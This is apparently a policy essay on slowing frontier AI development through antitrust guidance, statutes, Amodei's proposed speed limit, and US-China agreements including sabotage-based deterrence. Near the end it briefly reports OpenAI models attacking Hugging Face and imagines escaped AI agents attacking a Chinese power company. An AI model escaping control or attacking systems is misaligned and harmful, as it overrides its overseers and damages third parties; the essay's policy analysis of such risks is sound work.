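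Six days after Amodei's September essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the first lawsuit against the four companies that make them (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The evidence for an agreement looks thin, because the statements did not say how much any company would slow down, and American courts require more than proof that competitors acted alike. A precise conditional promise that rivals publicly accepted would be much stronger evidence.

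Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is compatible with Felstead's analysis. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that the work is acceptably safe, before any training run it expects to raise capability significantly. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not restrict a company that does this alone. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that even joint safety work has more legal room than the debate suggests. However, agreeing on how fast to develop products carries much more legal risk than sharing a testing method.

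### Guidance, an exemption or a statute

The least drastic remedy is guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the agencies to state in the new version when a pause would come under the rule of reason. Most of the antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One suggested that the agencies reply promptly when companies ask them to review a plan in advance. The same expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

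Guidance would still leave companies open to suits by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September, because neither group has to follow federal enforcement policy.

An exemption could stop those lawsuits, but it has powerful opponents. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has since called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

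A bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt from antitrust law only the sharing of information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). It would not cover an agreement on the speed of AI development. An American waiver would also leave European competition law in place, and Europe has no equivalent body that companies could ask for a waiver (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

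Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers suing the companies don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. A statute can also penalize violations, while an antitrust exemption would let the companies agree to stop but leave them to enforce the agreement themselves.

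### Rules in force and proposed

None of the general rules now in force in California, the European Union or Washington sets a limit on how fast companies can develop AI. Most require disclosure or testing, and some have no penalty.

| Rule | Does it limit pace? | Who can punish a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, it requires disclosure | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
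| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Not directly, but it requires testing and risk reduction | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Testing framework under the June 2026 executive order | No, it offers voluntary testing before release | Nobody |
| Commerce Department's export-control action of June 2026 | It restricted access to two finished models | The Commerce Department |
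| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | No, it covers controls and audits | Nobody |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Yes, if Congress enacts them | The government or licensed testers could block training and release |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new frontier models before releasing them, and tell the state about serious incidents. If a company's framework included a promise to pause, the state could therefore fine the company for breaking it. But a company can amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with a large developer's revenue. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, which is about $1 million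 every eight minutes.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says it used fewer for most of its 2026 models, so the duty to report before release may not apply to them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers more models.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine, 3 percent of annual turnover, is about 11 days of revenue, which could be too little to deter a company that hoped to gain a decisive lead. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the European market may deter companies more. However, the EU's AI Act mainly covers models on that market, so it places weaker limits on a model that a company uses only for its own research.

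The US executive order of 2 June led to a framework under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) reports that the capability threshold is classified. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a model's distribution within days, but weaker evidence that it could limit training, which a company can continue in private.

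The White House Accord commits its signatories to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even with legal force, its present terms would require audits but leave the companies free to race.

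### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test models, and can block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
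4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's own 14 days to competitive pressure. Amodei is in much the same position as the hockey player, who would accept a rule for everyone but not the full disadvantage of following it alone. One example of that pressure came the day before the essay appeared, when Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the gains in its Gemini model, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

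A wait interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, but people and older models can continue that work. A company might also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "significantly more capable". Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during its own wait. A law with the same exception would require someone, probably the embedded evaluators, to judge whether a project such as making a model more reliable was safety or capability research.

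The fifth principle is closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability advances no faster than safety. It could slow development much more than a fixed wait, or hardly at all, depending on who sets the thresholds and how they measure safety.

### Who benefits from the rules

Critics suspect that the largest companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition, which is called regulatory capture. David Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models. Amodei replied in August that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models. For example, the rules proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue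 or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

Exemptions address the complaint about start-ups better than the one about rivals near the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race. Under them, the government would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

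A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gave the critics further grounds for criticism. Politico published the confidential draft in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

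Anthropic said its wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees on both points.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the leaked bill better than it fits the speed limit. The bill would have made it harder to stop a leading company's model. A waiting period most hinders the company whose newest model would speed up its research the most, while companies well behind the frontier would be exempt and could use the time to catch up. Anthropic could still gain if the rule held back its closest rivals. But a rule can benefit the companies that asked for it and still reduce the danger, so whether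 it also restrains them is a more useful test than whether they profit.

### Weak enforcement and political enforcement

Weak inspection could make even a large fine ineffective. Anthropic's leaked bill would let auditors certify themselves and be paid by the company they audited, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If that reduced the share of breaches they caught from a half to a tenth, the fine needed to deter breaches would rise fivefold.

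Karpf raises a similar problem with embedded evaluators. They would work beside company staff who earn far more, and many evaluators might hope to get jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose. Bank supervisors have more authority, he says, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's third principle would add a legal requirement, but that alone would not make the evaluators independent. Their pay would probably also have to come from the government or a levy on the whole industry.

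Officials who can withdraw a model within days could also misuse that power, by favouring one company over another or using a safety rule to settle a political dispute. The leaked bill guarded against this by requiring a court's approval to suspend a model and allowing only Commerce to seek it. But a court may take weeks to decide, and imminent harm is hard to prove when a company has only begun to train a model. Congress could instead allow a short emergency halt that expires unless a court extends it, so that the government could act quickly while a court kept the final decision.

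### Companies and rivals beyond the law's reach

Companies might move dangerous work abroad to escape a national law, but large data centres are harder to move than staff, and the United States already controls exports of advanced chips. Congress could also apply the rules to any company that sells AI in the United States, much as the EU does for its own market. A sales rule would miss models that a company used only for research, but Congress could regulate American companies wherever they train models, just as it forbids them to bribe foreign officials.

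American law would still not restrain foreign companies that don't need American customers. Sacks says regulation would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same limits. Kahn replies that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. But those rules do not slow the development of more capable models. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If every wait delayed American companies by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would last for only two or three generations of models.

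## Enforcement between states, and the case of the United States and China

Congress can fine an American company or stop its training runs, but neither the American nor the Chinese government can do that to the other. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but either government can veto them. If one broke an agreement on AI, the other would have to respond alone or with whatever allies it could persuade to join it.

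### Punishment without an enforcer

The simplest response to a breach is to match it, so if one country restarts development, the other does too. This threat is credible because carrying it out benefits the country that made it. With Gan's payoffs, a country whose rival has advanced gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. However, matching recreates the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent, and it comes too late once the response window has closed.

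Economic sanctions punish a violator without restarting the race. If sanctions were certain to follow a breach, they would deter it as long as the violator stood to lose more than 0.7, its gain from advancing alone. But sanctions don't shut down data centres, and they also hurt the country that imposes them, which gives it less reason to carry out the threat after a breach. Broad sanctions between the United States and China would be especially expensive because the two countries trade so much.

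Withholding supplies can slow the violator's project directly, if the violator can't quickly find another source. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals. Carmakers abroad soon ran short of magnets, and by June negotiators had agreed a framework for resuming shipments. But each such threat gives the victim a reason to develop its own supply.

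A threat to withhold something also works only if the other side can get it by complying. If the United States refuses to sell China its best chips no matter what China does, it can't punish a breach by withholding them. It would first have to offer to sell some of them as part of the agreement.

The last resort is to damage the violator's project by sabotage or force. This could take away what the violator hoped to gain, but it could also start a war.

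### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes to build deterrence on this last threat. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them.
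2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would not wait for it.
3. AI projects are vulnerable to spying, hacking and physical attack.
4. A state that tries to get superintelligence alone should therefore expect sabotage, and this expectation should make it hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then hack a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the site only if all of that failed. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

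Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of how likely a rival must be to find a project in time for the threat of sabotage to deter a breach. Suppose that sabotage always works if the rival finds the project in time, and that both countries then return to restraint. Development reduces the violator's payoff by 0.8, whereas holding back would have reduced it by 0.2, so the violator gets 1.9. It would get 2.5 by complying and 3.2 if nobody found the project in time. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a breach only if the chance of finding the project in time is at least 54 percent. For the threat of a race, the minimum is only 32 percent, because a race leaves the violator much worse off than a wrecked project does.

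The rival also has to be willing to attack. Suppose sabotage has a chance w of starting a war that leaves both countries with nothing, and otherwise restores restraint. It is better than racing if

(1 − w) × 2.5 > 1.0,

which holds as long as w is below 60 percent. That limit is so high because Gan puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent. For a government that puts it at 10 percent, the payoff from racing rises to 1.9 and the limit falls to 24 percent. The threat is therefore most credible from a government that is very afraid of AI, and such a government would also accept the greatest risk of war.

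The first difficulty is detecting a breach. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival may watch chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm. It might act too late to matter, or act on a false alarm and attack a country that had kept its word. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that large AI projects are hard to hide from spies, and that deterrence has never required perfectly clear red lines. A government considering a breach can't be sure what its rival knows, which should make it more cautious. This reply is more convincing for a company with thousands of staff than for a small military project at an undeclared site.

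The risk of escalation is a harder objection to answer. A saboteur has to strike first, based on a guess about what a project will become, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Defenders of MAIM can point out that governments often tolerate covert attacks, as when the Stuxnet malware wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it replaced the centrifuges. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because developers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary software fault, and a government can't easily threaten to do something it plans to deny.

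States that expect sabotage will also try to make their projects harder to attack. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A government could similarly spread its chips over many sites, bury some of them and store copies of a model's weights elsewhere. But dispersed training is slower and more expensive, so the threat of sabotage would delay a project even if it couldn't stop it. Sabotage might then support an agreement by lengthening the response window, but it would be a poor replacement for one. It could also discourage states from allowing inspections, because inspectors would learn which sites to attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security.

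### Three designs for an agreement

Amodei ranks four possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest, according to the Radio France Internationale report republished in 阿波罗新闻网's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026):

1. Both countries ban a few clearly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Amodei thinks this is quite likely, because bioterrorism would hurt everyone.
2. Both test models before release for serious risks in hacking, biology and alignment, which means whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A global standards body could oversee the tests, but either side might secretly use an untested model, for example in its army.
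3. Both accept a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers this difficult but not impossible, because slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast would cost little strategic advantage and could make development much safer.
4. Both greatly slow AI development or pause it. Amodei supports proposing this but doubts that it will happen soon, because a secret breach could change the balance of power.

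Amodei's general rule is that an agreement must either be almost impossible to cheat on or be limited enough that a breach would not threaten the other side's survival. The lower levels are easier because they keep T close to C, but they also achieve less. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections and hardly needs them, since neither government wants to hand that decision to a machine.

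The speed limit is the first level that would slow the race itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in a model. The median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, are that the wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

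Amodei compares a speed limit to SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and both superpowers then fitted more warheads to each missile. Satellites cannot show how long a company waits before using a new model for research, so each country would probably need evaluators inside the other's companies, where they would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

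The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes much further. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Companies can train models only in audited clusters, and they make their research transparent. Gan's test of how long a pause can last suggests that a five-year pause would require cheap monitoring, a fast response or slower growth in compute.

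*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, would halt development earlier and possibly for decades. It would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, which is less than some existing open-weight models used. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, used about four times the limit. The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI.

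Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, and each could verify compliance independently. Intelligence agencies and police would help locate existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in the longer version that verification is central because the parties don't trust each other.

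| | Amodei's speed limit | Plan A | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who monitors** | Not settled | Inspectors in declared data centres | The coalition's inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence |
| **What counts as a breach** | Improving AI with AI faster than agreed | Undeclared compute, or training outside audited clusters | Banned training or research, or more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside monitored sites |
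| **What follows a breach** | No set penalty, but the terms should limit the harm | The other country restarts, in Gan's model of a pause | Members may take protective actions, including sabotage or military force |

The draft's penalties are the strongest, and they raise the same problems as sabotage. A treaty could make an attack more legitimate and require more evidence beforehand, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would still not be safe. The penalty is more believable against a weak country outside the treaty. The draft's backers expect most other countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions to persuade reluctant ones. They estimate that if the United States and China paused without worldwide enforcement, a third competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

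They also admit that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because they believe nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A government that thinks researchers will solve that problem in a year or two would have little reason to accept decades of restraint.

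### Whether the American lead is long enough

Amodei wants companies in democracies to slow down together, but only as far as their lead over China allows. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects that got ahead could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones, even if they kept control of their AI.

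The obvious way to gain more time is to lengthen the lead. Amodei proposes ending sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. He also proposes protecting model weights from theft and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. He believes these measures could widen the American lead considerably over the next three to five years and give democracies more bargaining power. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies mainly need to avoid helping China catch up.

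Timing is a problem for this plan. In his September essay, Amodei says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but backers of the draft superintelligence agreement estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Export controls might eventually lengthen the lead enough, but Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months.

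The AI Futures Project concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or the draft superintelligence agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down. The opening pause is the plan's weak point, because it uses up some of the lead before China has promised anything, and China could use the time to catch up.

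David Sacks thinks adversaries would do that. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and sides with Trump, who opposes slowing down and has said the United States is about a year ahead.

Gan's model supports part of this argument. If the follower keeps racing, a waiting period before the leader uses new models for research makes the leader's own development safer but raises the global risk of catastrophe. Most of the delay comes late in the race, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. But in the same model, a mutual pause lowers the risk for both, and slowing the follower's research, or the spread of knowledge to it, gives the leader more time to respond. Sacks's case is therefore strongest against a unilateral slowdown and much weaker against a verified agreement that slows China too.

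All three positions treat China as a rival that will exploit any opportunity. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz also objects that Amodei's recommendations inflame relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the belief that the first country to reach human-level general AI will win everything. If that belief is wrong, the controls protect a less valuable lead than their supporters think, and they still damage relations.

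### Where relations stand

Xi came to Washington for a state visit in late September 2026. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The 2015 understanding on hacking also included a hotline. A hotline doesn't limit either country's AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But officials can report only what they know, and in July OpenAI did not at first realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

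The two governments have discussed AI before, including in Geneva in May 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying restraint. This would not commit either country to slowing down, but it could save months of negotiation if both later wanted to.

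The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the Trump administration has also allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. Supporters of the controls think such sales give away part of the US lead. The sales could also give Washington something to withdraw if China broke an agreement, but only if Washington made them depend on China's restraint.

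On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

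These controls give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do, because American developers don't depend on Chinese models. They may matter more inside China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. From these registrations, the government will learn more about what its companies have built, which it would need to know to hold them to an international limit.

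Chinese officials say they want AI to remain under human control and that other countries should not obstruct China's development. Both points appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023. On 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had always supported developing AI for good and opposed attempts to smear it. The Shanghai news site Guancha (2026) reported her remarks in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, where it accused American technology leaders of fearing both runaway AI and being overtaken by China. In the title, Guancha complains that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to slow AI development.

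Chinese commentators also doubt the motives of American companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it raised the idea of a pause in June. Sacks has a similar suspicion, although he wants the United States to keep its lead.

Some senior Chinese scientists share the fear of losing control of AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, in calling for a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval. Their proposal is close to Amodei's third level, and it shows that influential people in China would understand the case for a speed limit. But these scientists don't decide what China's government or army does.

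China's main objection to an agreement would probably be that it kept China behind the United States. Amodei wants any global slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept permanent second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions that would throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. The United States would then be using access to its chips to obtain restraint from both countries rather than a lasting American lead.

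For the threat to work, Beijing would have to believe that Washington would ease the restrictions if China complied, even under a later president. It would also have to prefer the agreement to retaliating with its control of rare earths. A fixed American lead would make that harder, judging by Japan, which left the naval treaties over a ratio that its new leaders would no longer accept. Setting the same capability limit for both countries would let China catch up to the limit but not pass it. Beijing might accept that, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect.
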